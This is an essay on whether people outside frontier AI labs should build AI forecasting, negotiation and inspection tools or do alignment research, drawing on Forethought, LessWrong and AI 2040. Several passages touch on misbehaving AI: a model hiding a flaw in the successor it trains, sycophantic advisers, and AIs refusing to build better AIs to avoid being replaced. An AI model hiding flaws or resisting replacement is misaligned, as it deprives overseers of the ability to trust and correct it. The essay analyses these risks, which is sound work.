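# Can outsiders help the transition to superintelligence with AI for epistemics and AI for coordination, or should they do direct technical work?

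## What is the dispute, and who counts as an outsider?

Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI that far exceeds the best humans, and large human organisations, at nearly all cognitive work. It does not exist yet, but several companies are trying to build it. Those that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier laboratories. The transition is the period from today's AI until superintelligence exists and the world has settled into whatever follows. Many people fear that the transition could end in catastrophe, for instance because nobody can control the new systems, and some of them work on preventing one. Many of these people work outside the frontier laboratories, and they disagree about what they should do.

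A capable software engineer in that position could spend the next two years building an AI forecasting adviser for government officials. It would estimate the probability of, say, a rival country matching the best American models within a year, explain its reasoning, and keep a public record of how its earlier forecasts turned out. Or she could do alignment research, running experiments on models that anyone can download to learn how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The two jobs require many of the same skills, and an official can ignore a forecast as easily as a laboratory can ignore a paper. The dispute is about which job does more to make the transition go well.

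Supporters of the forecasting adviser and similar tools make claims of different strengths. The best-known version is in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition. It concerns existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or some comparably permanent disaster. It argues that speeding up helpful AI applications will "often be higher leverage" than direct technical work, and that perhaps 30% of the people working on existential risk should make it a focus now, rising to more than half once the applications become important. These figures cover more than tools for reasoning and agreement, because Forethought's applications also include systems that automate alignment research, protect computer networks and watch for dangerous pathogens. *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong,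 is narrower and bolder. It proposes massively increasing society's collective reasoning and coordination, "potentially as an even higher priority than technical alignment", though its author told a commenter under the post that the two approaches were probably complementary. Neither text recommends abandoning alignment research, and the dispute is about which kind of work the next person should do.

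### Outsiders and insiders

An outsider is someone who is trying to make the transition go well but is neither an employee of a frontier lab nor a senior official. Most outsiders belong to the AI safety community, such as researchers at nonprofits and universities, forecasters, auditors, and people who write about AI policy. An insider is an employee of a frontier lab, and in this debate usually one who worries about safety. Senior officials are a separate group because they make some of the decisions that outsiders hope to influence. The general public is also a separate group, made up of people whose opinion affects those decisions but who don't work on the problem.

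Some cases are borderline. A tester at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, counts as an outsider even while a laboratory gives her access to an unreleased model and the computing time to study it. A researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also counts, because he works for the government but is not a senior official. Someone who leaves a laboratory for a nonprofit becomes an outsider as soon as she leaves, although her old job may still count against her when a government is looking for a neutral auditor.

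Outsiders also become insiders, and the engineer could apply to a laboratory. Insiders see unpublished results, use better models and more computing power, and can get permission to change how the company trains its systems. An outsider has none of this by default, but she can criticise a laboratory without risking her job or her shares in it, has a better claim to neutrality, and can offer one result to every laboratory at once. So even if some technical work is worth doing, it may not be worth doing from outside. The same is true of a tool that a laboratory could build into its own products.

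### The kinds of work

AI for epistemics covers AI systems and tools meant to help people or institutions form accurate beliefs, such as forecasters, fact-checkers and advisers. Lukas Finnveden's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024) divides the field in two. Some projects improve AI's ability to find things out about the world, relative to its other abilities. Others deal with how the findings spread, and try to make people trust AI neither too much nor too little.

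One of Finnveden's example projects would help the engineer directly. Training a forecasting system takes a large supply of questions with known answers. An AI model can write these questions thousands at a time and find the answers in later reports. The developers then score the system's forecasts and train it to do better. If they can build a strong model from old data alone, they can also test its long-range forecasts immediately by asking about events that happened years after its data ends.

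Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes a quite different project called "community notes for everything". Readers would see a short piece of context beside a misleading claim anywhere on the internet, if a large share of readers found that context helpful. The social network X already runs a similar system for its own posts. A commenter on the societal uplift post called X's system probably the most successful recent thing in the category and pointed out that its algorithm is simple. Plenty of useful work in this area may need little advanced AI.

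AI for coordination covers tools meant to help parties find, make, verify and keep agreements. Forethought says the aim is to make it faster and cheaper for groups to resolve disagreements, identify coalitions and negotiate deals that benefit everyone. In automated negotiation, each party has an AI system that bargains on its behalf based on its priorities, while a neutral system that all the parties trust looks for a deal they can all accept. The neutral system can use facts that the parties would not reveal to each other, and it can search through far more possible deals than human negotiators have time to consider.

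Automated inspection addresses a later stage, when the parties know what they want to agree to but do not trust each other to comply. Suppose two countries would both accept a limit on the training of very large AI models, but each suspects the other would cheat, and neither will let foreign inspectors read its secrets. An AI inspector could examine the confidential records and report only whether the country had kept to the limit. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar discuss this idea, under the name "structured transparency", in a conversation published by Forethought.

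Direct technical work is research that makes AI models safer or measures whether they are safe. It includes alignment research, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model as it computes), evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do), and audits (in which independent examiners check a model or a laboratory's claims about it).

A typical alignment project for an outsider would be an experiment in scalable oversight, the search for ways people can supervise AI on problems too hard for them to check unaided. The researcher gives volunteers a difficult question and an AI system's argument for some answer. One group sees the whole argument, while another sees it broken into small steps and spot-checks a few. If the second group accepts more of the correct answers and fewer of the wrong ones, the method is worth trying on harder material. In an evaluation, a tester might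 give a model a series of computer systems to break into under controlled conditions, record how many it manages, and report the result to the laboratory and perhaps to a government.

These categories overlap enough to affect the verdict. An evaluation helps officials understand the world better, which is also the aim of AI for epistemics. An inspection system for a treaty may depend on years of technical research into tamper-proof chips. The simplest way to sort such cases is by what the work examines. Evaluations and audits examine a model, so they are technical work. Verifying an agreement means checking whether a party has kept its promise, so it is coordination, and Forethought classifies it that way too.

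Finnveden's Forethought essay counts scalable oversight as a way to improve AI's epistemic abilities, and suggests an independent organisation to grade how truthful popular AI systems are. By the rule just given, both are technical work. So is research on automating alignment research, although Forethought lists it among its applications. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is a harder case. A commenter on *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory* called it probably the biggest barrier to using AI models as personal advisers, but it counts as technical work here because the people who can remove it are the technical researchers who train or study the models. These choices affect the comparison, because outside evaluators are among the most visible outsiders in the field, and counting their work as epistemics would give that route a much stronger record.

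### Three sceptical claims

People who doubt the tools often slide between three claims that need different evidence.

The simplest objection is that the tools will not work. A tool for epistemics works if its users end up with more accurate beliefs than they would have had without it, and a tool for coordination works if it helps the parties reach better agreements or keep them more reliably. A sceptic may doubt that either will happen, since some models invent facts or flatter their users. Supporters reply that the tools will work, and that some could work now. The societal uplift post argues that society is leaving a good deal of value unused even in existing models. Researchers can test this part of the dispute with ordinary experiments, by giving some people the tool and others nothing.

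Another sceptic grants that the tools will work but expects the transition to go the same way regardless, for one of several reasons. Adoption may fail, meaning that the people whose decisions matter don't use the tools. A forecasting adviser with an excellent record has no effect if no minister consults it. The rival parties may also understand each other and still want incompatible things. Finally, there may not be enough time. Takeoff, the rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, would last years if slow but only months if fast, and months may be too little time for any institution to change its habits. *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory* accepts that the strategy fails if takeoff is really fast.

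Supporters of AI for epistemics and coordination claim in turn that hardly anyone with power wants a catastrophe, so leaders would choose differently if they saw the danger clearly and could trust each other's promises. The relevant evidence is what governments and laboratories have done when they received better information. There is not much of it, and experiments with volunteers cannot settle the question.

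A sceptic can also accept that the tools will work and matter, but still advise the engineer to do something else because others will build them anyway. This objection is about counterfactual impact, the difference a piece of work makes compared with what would have happened without it. AI companies already have strong commercial reasons to sell good advice. If the engineer releases her forecasting adviser one month before a laboratory releases a better one, her work has given people access to such a tool only one month earlier.

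Forethought concedes that it is hard to imagine anyone bringing an important AI application forward by decades. It thinks the gain might be a few weeks or months for the most obviously profitable applications, and hopes for many months or even years for those with weaker commercial incentives. Its strategy is differential acceleration, which means bringing risk-reducing applications of AI forward relative to risk-increasing ones. On this view, a short lead can be worth having if a protective ability then arrives before the danger it protects against. In his Forethought essay, Finnveden similarly advises outsiders to avoid problems that more computing power will solve by itself, or that industry already has reason to put huge effort into.

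The supporters have more to prove in one respect. Their case holds only if the tools work, change the transition and depend on outsiders for their timing, whereas a sceptic has to be right about only one of these points. But the case for doing alignment research outside the laboratories also rests on several conditions. The method has to work, a laboratory has to use it, and the laboratory must not have been about to find it anyway. A weakness in the case for the forecasting adviser is therefore not enough reason for the engineer to choose alignment, because she needs to know which case is weaker.

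All of this assumes that the tools will do some good if they have any effect, which their supporters do not take for granted. Forethought warns that some coordination tools could help small cliques gain and keep power, and describes in a separate essay how AI could make the world harder to understand, by accident or because someone wants it to.

### How the argument developed

- 2022: Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, dismisses the idea that AI tools for better reasoning could rescue the transition.
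- August 2024: Finnveden publishes his essay on which projects in AI for epistemics are worth an outsider's time.
- March 2025: Forethought publishes its paper on AI tools for existential security and asks a large part of the field to change direction.
- 2025: The societal uplift post appears on LessWrong and raises the possibility that such work should rank above technical alignment.
- December 2025: Forethought begins to describe particular tools in detail in its design sketches.
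- 2026: ForeWord, Forethought's newsletter, carries further proposals, among them "AI tools for strategic awareness" and "AI for AI for Epistemics".
- 2026: Critics who share the general aim object that careless versions of the tools could backfire, and that some conflicts do not come from misunderstanding.

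## How could better reasoning and coordination make the transition safer?

However accurate it is, an AI tool makes the transition safer only if four things happen in a row:

1. The tool gives a better answer than people would otherwise have had.
2. Someone with power over the transition uses it.
3. That person makes a different decision as a result.
4. The different decision lowers the risk of catastrophe.

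The same chain applies to coordination tools. A tool can find a deal that the parties had missed, which they can then decide to sign, or it can provide evidence that the other side is keeping its word, which can help them decide to stick to an agreement.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so the chances multiply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a tool has an 80% chance of giving a better answer and the deciding official has a 50% chance of using it. A better answer would change her decision 20% of the time, and the changed decision would lower the risk by five percentage points. The expected reduction is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 5, or 0.4 of a percentage point. Making sure that she uses the tool would raise that to 0.8, while making the tool perfect would raise it only to 0.5, though an engineer who enjoys building things may still choose to work on accuracy.

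### One decision, step by step

Suppose an AI lab's models already write most of its code. A team proposes that the models also choose the experiments, run them and train their own successor, while the staff read a weekly summary. Each generation of models could then build a better one in less time than the previous generation took. People in the field call this recursive self-improvement, and they call a runaway version an intelligence explosion. The lab's leaders must approve or reject the plan, and they believe a rival is a few months behind.

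The leaders need to know how likely the models are to hide a flaw in the successor from the people reading the summaries. An AI adviser could estimate this, but nobody has a set of similar cases to check the estimate against. Finnveden, in his essay for Forethought, suggests starting with forecasts of events one to twelve months away. Researchers could learn from the results which kinds of argument tend to be right, then favour those kinds on longer-term questions. He would also have a red team (people who play the adversary) make the adviser as subtly misleading as possible, to see whether its users notice. If the users don't notice, they should assume that a scheming AI could mislead them about the distant future too. This test matters here because the leaders' best adviser may be the model whose promotion they are discussing.

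The leaders also have to consult the adviser before they make up their minds. An outsider's adviser would forecast much better with the laboratory's unpublished test results, but the laboratory may refuse to share them.

Suppose the adviser puts the chance of a hidden flaw at 15%. Leaders who had assumed 2% may well reject the plan. But the estimate wouldn't change the minds of those who already believed 15% and meant to go ahead because their rival would do the same. A coordination tool might. For example, an inspection system could show each company whether people are still in charge of the other's research.

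Holding off for six months lowers the risk if they spend the time on better ways of supervising the models, or if the rival waits too. It could raise the risk if the rival is more careless and takes the lead.

### The timing argument

*AI Tools for Existential Security*, a Forethought paper by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, calls for much of the field to change direction. It bases its case for differential acceleration on the speed of AI progress. When AI is improving fast, systems built a few months apart can differ greatly in ability, so even a small speedup may determine whether a protective application arrives before the danger.

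Suppose AI that can run a laboratory's research arrives in month 20, and a reliable way to check its work arrives in month 23. For three months, laboratories could automate their research without a reliable way to check it. Developing the check four months sooner would eliminate that gap. If the check were instead due in month 30, developing it four months sooner would shorten the gap from ten months to six.

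Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that there should be some room to speed up almost any AI application, even though companies are already eager to sell AI. They reason that money and talent keep flowing into the industry because there are more opportunities than people have taken up. They propose several ways to do this.

Outsiders can help by supplying data. Models get good at tasks for which developers have examples or a way of scoring attempts, and many useful tasks have neither. To help AI steer leaders away from big mistakes, an outsider could compile a dataset of past decisions with the errors marked. To help automate research in some field, they could save the working notes and conversations behind its papers as training material. A good benchmark can be more useful than the data, because developers compete on it and can sometimes train against it automatically. A benchmark for negotiation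 tools would score the deals they produce.

Developers can also improve the software around a model, known as scaffolding, which might let the model search for documents or check its own work. The next model may make the scaffolding obsolete, but Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think it could still be worth building if the months of extra performance fall in a critical period.

Outsiders can also help institutions adopt AI tools. A ministry might not use a capable AI adviser because the interface is bad, because nobody there has heard of the supplier, or because it has no safe way to upload confidential papers. Outsiders can work on these problems before a capable adviser exists. Complementary technology, such as a privacy system for those papers, may take longer to build than the adviser.

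The last lever is how computing power (compute) is allocated. As AI systems take over research, progress on an application will increasingly depend on how much compute it receives. A laboratory might have enough compute to run a hundred thousand automated researchers and assign nearly all of them to making its models more capable. Outsiders could try to persuade its leaders, or a government, to reserve a share of compute for protective applications.

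Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt stress that people can mostly do this work unilaterally. An engineer needs nobody's permission to publish a dataset, whereas delaying a dangerous capability may require the agreement of every developer who could build it. They also prefer it to political work for many people, because engineers can build different tools in parallel, while lobbyists compete for the attention of the same few officials. Their argument holds for building the tools, but much less for getting the powerful to use them, and reserving a share of compute depends entirely on somebody else's consent.

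Supporters give two reasons why work on AI for epistemics and coordination will often beat direct technical work. The first is that AI systems will eventually do most of the thinking, so this work helps steer far more of it. The second is that few people have explored the area relative to its importance. Supporters don't quantify either reason, and the second gets weaker as more people take the advice. The first also applies equally to automated alignment research, which counts as technical work here. To favour tools for reasoning and agreement in particular, a supporter needs some reason to think that the danger comes from bad reasoning and failed agreement.

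### The threshold argument

Raymond D argues in the societal uplift post that, since basically nobody wants the world to end, people would cause a catastrophe only because they misunderstood their situation, could not act together, or could not steer their own institutions. He supposes that a society above some threshold of these abilities, possibly a high one, can largely eliminate the existential risks it creates. He also expects AI to make very large improvements in these abilities possible as it becomes more dangerous. A society above the threshold could decline to build superintelligence until it knew how to do so safely, which would give it as long as it needed to solve alignment.

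A dictatorship, or a misaligned AI in charge of everything, might also be coherent enough not to destroy itself. Raymond D therefore adds that the society must stay anchored to what is good, and says in a footnote that this is probably the tricky part.

Readers of *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory* questioned its opening premise. One pointed out that a catastrophe could also come from failing to understand something important in time, from careless thinking, or from spreading the best understanding too slowly. Raymond D replied that he was leaving a lot out, and that "epistemics" was a stretch for everything he meant. But if every kind of mistake counts as a failure of reasoning, the premise is nearly true by definition and gives little guidance about which tool to build. The premise also covers only people who want a catastrophe, not people who would knowingly risk one. The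 post mentions people who would accept a substantial risk of misaligned AI if it might bring medical advances in time to save their families.

The same reader doubted that the threshold exists. He thought that improving reasoning and coordination is an endless task, and that no level of ability makes a society permanently safe. But he thought people might reach a position where they could be fairly confident about a very long future, provided they kept improving their methods. Raymond D agreed, and restated the goal as a tipping point after which society can keep solving new problems as they come up. In another reply, he described it as the point where society is wise enough to give its own further improvement the right priority.

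This version of the argument is better because improvement only has to keep pace with new dangers, though it also has to lead to further improvement. Finnveden gives a reason why it might. He says people often choose to learn the truth when the choice is clear, but people who reason badly cannot tell which methods lead to it. Bad reasoning can therefore entrench itself, and so can good reasoning. Nobody has shown how well a society must reason before its reasoning keeps improving, or how far today's societies are from that point.

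Raymond D thinks society could reach it without much better AI. He suspects the models of 2025 may already be good enough for uses where nearly everyone would need their own AI model. More advanced AI might be necessary for tasks such as international coordination or overseeing laboratories, but only a small number of people would have to use it.

#### Are institutions harder to align than AIs?

The strategy relies on institutions, which have their own alignment problem, according to the post. A government agency can drift from its purpose or resist correction, much as people fear an AI system might. One commenter took this as a claim that institutions are harder to align than AIs, and offered the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, as a counterexample. Congress can give it a goal such as maximum employment and stable prices, and it will more or less pursue that goal within legal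 and ethical limits. He argued that the Federal Reserve should be compared with a future AI that has its powers and skills, not with today's chatbots, and that if such an AI behaved as well as the Federal Reserve does, people would say alignment had been solved.

The commenter had misread a sentence, and Raymond D had not meant to compare the difficulty of the two. But the commenter still thought that institutions might be harder, and his reasons are good. Researchers cannot inspect the brains inside an institution as they can the numbers inside a model, or copy an institution and run tests on the copy. They also have no equivalent of gradient descent, which trains a model by adjusting it in many small steps towards better scores. And these institutions already exist and have power of their own.

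Raymond D pointed out in turn that aligning AI would not solve the institutional problem. An AI that ran the central bank would have to answer to somebody. If it answered to an institution, the same problem would remain, and if it answered to some combination of everyone's preferences, working out how to combine them would be a different hard problem. Overall, he judged that societal uplift would be very hard, but not obviously harder than aligning powerful AIs. That is a reasonable case for having some people work on it, but it doesn't show that the work should rank above technical alignment.

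### The offramp argument

A society might avoid the worst outcomes without becoming much wiser in general if its AI advisers gave the right warning in time. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, has suggested that sufficiently competent AI systems might realise that recursive self-improvement was too dangerous because they were not yet good enough at alignment, philosophy or strategy, and might then help people arrange a pause. He offers this as a goal for people who are fairly confident about aligning AI of roughly human ability but worried about the transition as a whole.

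Ben Goldhaber develops the idea in *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). He imagines AI systems that analyse policy for decision-makers across society by running simulations and mapping the possible consequences of each choice. Good systems of this kind would notice if an uncontrolled intelligence explosion were a likely outcome, and would advise against it. The premises come from his earlier essay, *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, which supposes that people turn to AI advisers they trust, and that the advisers deserve this trust because they use reliable methods and avoid deceiving themselves. It also supposes that the advisers share enough common ground for different systems and their users to trust one another's reasoning. Such advisers would warn against an intelligence explosion if, and only if, it was dangerous. Humanity could then coordinate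 around their advice.

The "only if" is attractive because someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated can also support honest advisers, expecting them to give the all-clear. Goldhaber also quotes David Mannheim, another writer on AI risk, who observes that AI systems which build better AI systems are guaranteeing their own replacement, so they have a reason to refuse. This point helps Goldhaber less, because leaders could hardly rely on a warning from an adviser that was trying to avoid being replaced, even if the warning was correct.

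Goldhaber lists three ways in which the plan could fail:

- Developers could train the warning away. A company that profits from faster AI research has a motive to reward its models for sounding relaxed about it.
- Advisers could be sycophantic. Goldhaber wants them to act more like doctors, who serve a patient's health even when the patient would prefer to hear something else, and who have duties to public health as well.
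- Advice could fragment. If different models and their users have different views of the danger, some groups will listen to the cautious advisers while others race ahead.

Goldhaber uses game theory to describe fragmentation. In a stag hunt, everyone does best if all cooperate, and each hunter will cooperate if he trusts the others to. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the others do. If all the laboratories believed that an intelligence explosion would be a disaster, a pause would be like a stag hunt, and reassuring each laboratory that the others would pause might be enough to secure it. If one laboratory's adviser told it that racing was safe and profitable, it would want to race even if the others waited. Goldhaber proposes a shared system for settling disagreements between advisers, such as structured debate or new scientific institutions, which he expects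 to be easier to steer towards good reasoning than the models themselves.

A commenter raised a harder problem, which is that building an AI able to advise on the intelligence explosion could bring on the explosion before anyone is ready. Current AI systems need much more data than people do to learn the same thing. They become superhuman in games, mathematics and coding, where data or feedback is plentiful, but lag in philosophy and long-range strategy, where both are scarce. An adviser on the intelligence explosion would need the abilities that lag. If the only way to supply them is to make AI learn more from less data, doing so would also speed up AI progress in general.

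The offramp also depends on technical work. Its advisers must already be reasonably well aligned, although Goldhaber allows that carefully built tools without goals of their own might be enough. He recommends two projects. One is a shared body of knowledge that different advisers could reason from. The other is a set of evaluations that test whether models have the reasoning habits of a trustworthy adviser, which is also technical work. An engineer persuaded by this argument could reasonably end up in alignment research.

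### Showing the advice to people who decide

All these arguments depend on powerful people consulting the tools. Finnveden believes that most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from "unforced errors", because the great majority of powerful people don't want a takeover but many of them underestimate the danger. His probability of a takeover would more than halve if he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the danger. This is one person's estimate, and it is about accurate beliefs in general, so how much of this benefit a tool provides depends on how much it improves the beliefs of the people making the important decisions.

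He is especially interested in frontier laboratories and governments because they will have the best models and make the most important decisions when AI first becomes powerful enough to transform society. He can imagine laboratories steadily improving their models as forecasters and strategic analysts and sharing the results with other institutions, but he can just as easily imagine them using their models almost entirely for technical research. He wants laboratories and governments to see impressive AI advice as soon as possible, so that they choose the first course while there is time to prepare.

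Finnveden also argues for starting early because people are more willing to invest in a method of finding the truth before they know what conclusions it will lead to. At that stage, they expect it to support what they already believe. The leaders in the example might happily adopt an adviser a year before anyone proposes automating the laboratory's research. They will be much less keen if its first advice is against a plan they like.

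Demonstrations are a natural project for outsiders. Developers can measure how well a demonstration works, and it can still get people's attention if its methods are useless for later models or a richer competitor overtakes the organisation that made it. Finnveden recommends that outsiders build forecasting benchmarks and get forecasting services to important users as soon as the services work, or even before. He advises working closely with people in AI companies, who might then start similar projects inside. He is more hesitant about working with governments, because he expects enough friction there that developers should probably improve their tools elsewhere first.

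Finnveden has doubts about his own proposal. Leaders may ignore a demonstration of good forecasting and judge AI by their gut sense of how clever a model is, or by how fast it seems to be changing the world. Careful probability forecasting has also never become common among human professionals. Finnveden guesses that this is because it is not useful enough to let a good forecaster outcompete people with experience in a profession, and because professions change slowly. He expects AI forecasting to spread more easily, because AI developers already score their systems numerically and AI will eventually have many other advantages over human experts. Even so, he calls himself only "somewhat into" demonstrations as a route to impact. He also worried in August 2024 that the models were not yet good enough to be really helpful, a doubt that is now more dated than his others.

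### What the tools would do in a transition that went well

Two works describe what success might look like. In *The Choice Transition*, Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D (2024) point out that nobody chose much of what shapes the world. Markets, arms races and the spread of ideas regularly produce outcomes that no participant wanted. They argue that deliberate choice could come to dominate these forces if a sufficiently powerful actor or coalition could anticipate them far enough ahead, cared about the long run, and could coordinate to carry out its decisions. They think this change, once complete, would probably be permanent.

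AI could supply much of the foresight by showing people how their actions affect the distant future and helping them find plans that work. The essay also suggests three ways AI could help with coordination. Employees of a large organisation could question an AI system that understood the whole plan, instead of relying, as they do today, on a document that few of them absorb. AI negotiators could work out agreements for the parties to approve, and the parties could then delete the negotiators to keep any secrets safe. Where no court could enforce a deal, the parties could jointly set up an AI system to carry it out.

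None of this would make anyone care about the long run. The essay also doesn't assume that the people making the choices would be good, since its possible outcomes include an immortal dictator as well as a democratic world republic. A comment in ForeWord is more hopeful on that point, suggesting that cheap intelligence with the right infrastructure could let societies spread power more widely while still holding one another to account.

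*The Choice Transition* predicts that AI will transform the world before it is able to seize control, with most of the risk arriving midway through an intelligence explosion. The threshold argument depends on this sequence. There would then be a period when AI was strong enough to help people coordinate but still too weak to overpower them. A broad human coalition might take charge in that period, before anyone had to face the hardest parts of alignment. The paper says this is probably not feasible today but may become so in time. The same people made the timing and threshold arguments, so the agreement between these texts is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

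*AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, gives a far more detailed picture. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the group, which presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the mechanism in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Neither country trusts the other, so each must be able to catch the other cheating. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace existing chips through customer records and other means, and move them to data centres that both sides can audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of the chips. A country that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to turn them into a decisive advantage,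 which puts a rough limit on how long the pause can safely last. Most of this verification relies on inspectors, records and monitoring equipment. The group's follow-up post, *Plan A: Suggestions for Further Work*, suggests that reliable lie detectors and privacy-preserving AI auditing could make it much stronger. It recommends developing lie detectors in the open, so that no single government or company can capture them.

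In the scenario, AI systems as able as the best human experts are working on most of the world's problems by the mid-2030s, but politicians still have to act on the solutions. Alexander says the political will to do so comes from AI for epistemics, meaning forecasters and similar tools that have grown into a large collection of advisers for voters, politicians and the media. People trust these tools enough to believe that the recommended policies will go well and that the alternatives could be disastrous. The scenario also includes a policy to limit how persuasive AI may be, but the group admits it has not worked out where helping someone learn ends and persuading them begins.

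Semafor's column *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compared the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put aside politics and greed. The scenario deliberately assumes wise American leadership and is meant to be realistic only about how other countries behave. In Alexander's telling, an American president proposes the deal with China in the late 2020s because he is assumed to be wise, years before the trusted AI advisers do their main work. Supporters of AI for epistemics and coordination hope that good advice could persuade a real president to make that first offer, but the scenario isn't meant to show how.

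## Why might such tools make little difference?

A real president could have excellent AI advice and still never make that offer. Sceptics have several reasons for expecting the tools to change little, and a good answer to one often doesn't address the others.

### Institutions may change too slowly

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writing as So8res (2022) in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, put the chance of ruin from artificial general intelligence (AGI) within our lifetimes above 90%. He said his argument would fail if humanity rapidly became much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else. A reader replied that people should then use AI to make humanity more competent, and guessed that Soares might think this hopeless mainly because there would be too little time. The reader expected AI to become strong enough to improve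 institutions dramatically before it became strong enough to end humanity. But they thought the plan would fail if less than about three years separated the two, because they could hardly imagine large institutions changing faster than that, even with AI's help.

The three-year figure is a guess, but Soares gave an example of how institutions behave under pressure. He said the American government responded to COVID-19 by banning private testing, confiscating protective equipment that states had bought, and warning citizens not to use such equipment. He therefore thought it wishful to expect an early AI disaster to make everyone take the danger seriously.

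One participant in a forum debate about takeoff thought plausible estimates of the time available ran from two months to twenty years. That period starts when AI adds more to the pace of research than doubling the speed of human labour would. It ends when civilisation can build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's entire energy output. The estimates differ so much because nobody knows how fast research runs into diminishing returns, or how far AI will replace human researchers rather than only assist them.

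Forethought judged in 2026 that many useful tools could probably run on existing language models, whereas two years earlier the models had been the main obstacle. The period in which AI could help institutions has therefore begun, although AI's growing role in research and software development may also end that period sooner. The end could be gradual, with AI systems about as good as people at most skilled work existing for several years before vastly superhuman ones. Institutions would then face the final danger with human-level AI to help them and far less doubt that AI matters.

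Supporters therefore want institutions to start early. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends building, testing and integrating AI tools for collective decisions before the need is urgent, and removing rules that make it needlessly hard for governments to use advanced AI. Suppose a ministry needs eighteen months to approve and learn a new system, and the dangerous period lasts twelve. If it waits until the danger is obvious, it will be ready six months after the period ends. Starting a year earlier would give it six months of use. In *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, the career advisers at 80,000 Hours also want more people to speed up adoption, though they warn that the area is not mature.

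Mass adoption may also be unnecessary if, as Raymond D argued in *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory*, the uses that need the most advanced AI need the fewest users. Another participant in the debate would focus on the American executive branch and individual members of Congress rather than the general public, and credits Anthropic's Mythos model with getting the executive branch's attention without the public having to notice first.

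Relying on a few people saves time, but it leaves everyone else dependent on their judgement. One supporter of the tools would accept a somewhat higher chance of catastrophe to avoid a plan that includes a brief period of near-dictatorship, while others would choose the faster approach.

The objection that there is too little time is therefore strong against plans that need whole governments or electorates to change their habits, but much weaker against a plan that needs thirty people to take a briefing seriously. Both kinds of plan would probably fail if takeoff lasted two months. If it lasts several years, the number of people who have to act differently matters more than the exact speed.

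### Better information may not stop a race

The thirty people might take the briefing seriously and carry on racing. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) gives the best-known argument that better public understanding would not save anyone. Yudkowsky points out that the chips used for AI are everywhere and that researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He supposes that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, followed by weaker and weaker groups. He argues that even if every powerful developer held back, this would only delay the danger unless both hardware and software progress stopped worldwide.

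He concludes that somebody has to carry out what he calls a pivotal act, using AI to stop everyone else from building a lethal system. But he thinks that any AI strong enough to do this is too strong to be safe unless its developers have aligned it. His example of an act that is far too weak is having GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments about everything on Twitter. He thought this would be "cool" but would not stop Facebook's AI lab from destroying the world six months later.

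Yudkowsky chose an easy target, because a chatbot that argues with strangers is very different from an adviser that a president consults or an inspection system that lets two governments check each other's data centres. He also says that Facebook's laboratory was led by people who "vocally disdain" talk of AGI safety. Those leaders did not believe in the danger, so they are a poor example of people who recognise it and race anyway.

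Yudkowsky's point about weaker developers is harder to answer, because persuading the heads of five companies doesn't stop a sixth. But he makes an exception for a worldwide halt, which governments could in principle arrange. The AI Futures Project's plan for joint control of AI chips is an attempt at something similar. His conclusion therefore depends on his judgement that people won't cooperate on that scale, and coordination tools are meant to make such cooperation easier.

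Better information may not stop a race, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the head of a company believes that the risk of catastrophe is 10% if both he and his rival race, 12% if only the rival does, 8% if only he does, and 1% if neither does. Even if perfectly accurate forecasts confirmed these numbers, he would keep racing, because by stopping alone he would lose his company and raise the risk from 10% to 12%. If he could verify that the rival had stopped, he would face an 8% risk if he continued and a 1% risk if he stopped too. He might still continue, since he would collect most of the profit and bear only a tiny share of the risk.

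In the discussion under his post, Raymond D took some comfort in thinking that the average head of a frontier laboratory is at least somewhat worried about causing extinction. He contrasted laboratory heads with the heads of social media companies, who may be fine with making something bad for the world overall. But someone who is worried and races anyway already has much of the information a forecaster would supply, so their worry helps only if they would welcome a way to stop.

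Forecasts can also affect the race indirectly. A company that ignores a forecast may still respond to a regulator, a court or its own employees if they believe it. Much of what people call improving a company's incentives is improving the beliefs of those who can reward or punish it. But officials also have incentives to ignore forecasts, such as wanting their country to win.

If most of the people racing to build superintelligence would continue even with proof that the others had stopped, neither AI for epistemics nor AI for coordination will do much unless somebody forces them to stop. If they would stop given that proof, better forecasts are still not enough, but a trustworthy way to check compliance could help a great deal.

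### Some people would rather take the gamble

Some people, such as those hoping to save an ageing parent, want superintelligence soon even if everyone else would wait. One commenter, discussing a long delay of the kind the AI Futures Project recommends, guessed that waiting twenty years for superintelligence instead of ten would give people aged 60 to 89 an extra 30% chance of dying before it arrives.

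Suppose that superintelligence would cure ageing if it went well, and that a woman of 75 cares only about her own survival, as few grandmothers do. She is still alive in ten years, when the faster course would deliver superintelligence. The slower course takes ten years more, during which she has a 30% chance of dying, and then carries a 5% risk of catastrophe. Her chance of surviving the slower course is 70% of 95%, or about 67%, so the faster course is better for her if its risk of catastrophe is below about 33%. Her granddaughter has perhaps a 1% chance of dying in those extra ten years, and for her the faster course is better only if its risk is below about 6%. If that risk is 20%, the two could agree on every fact and still want opposite policies, so good information alone would not resolve their conflict.

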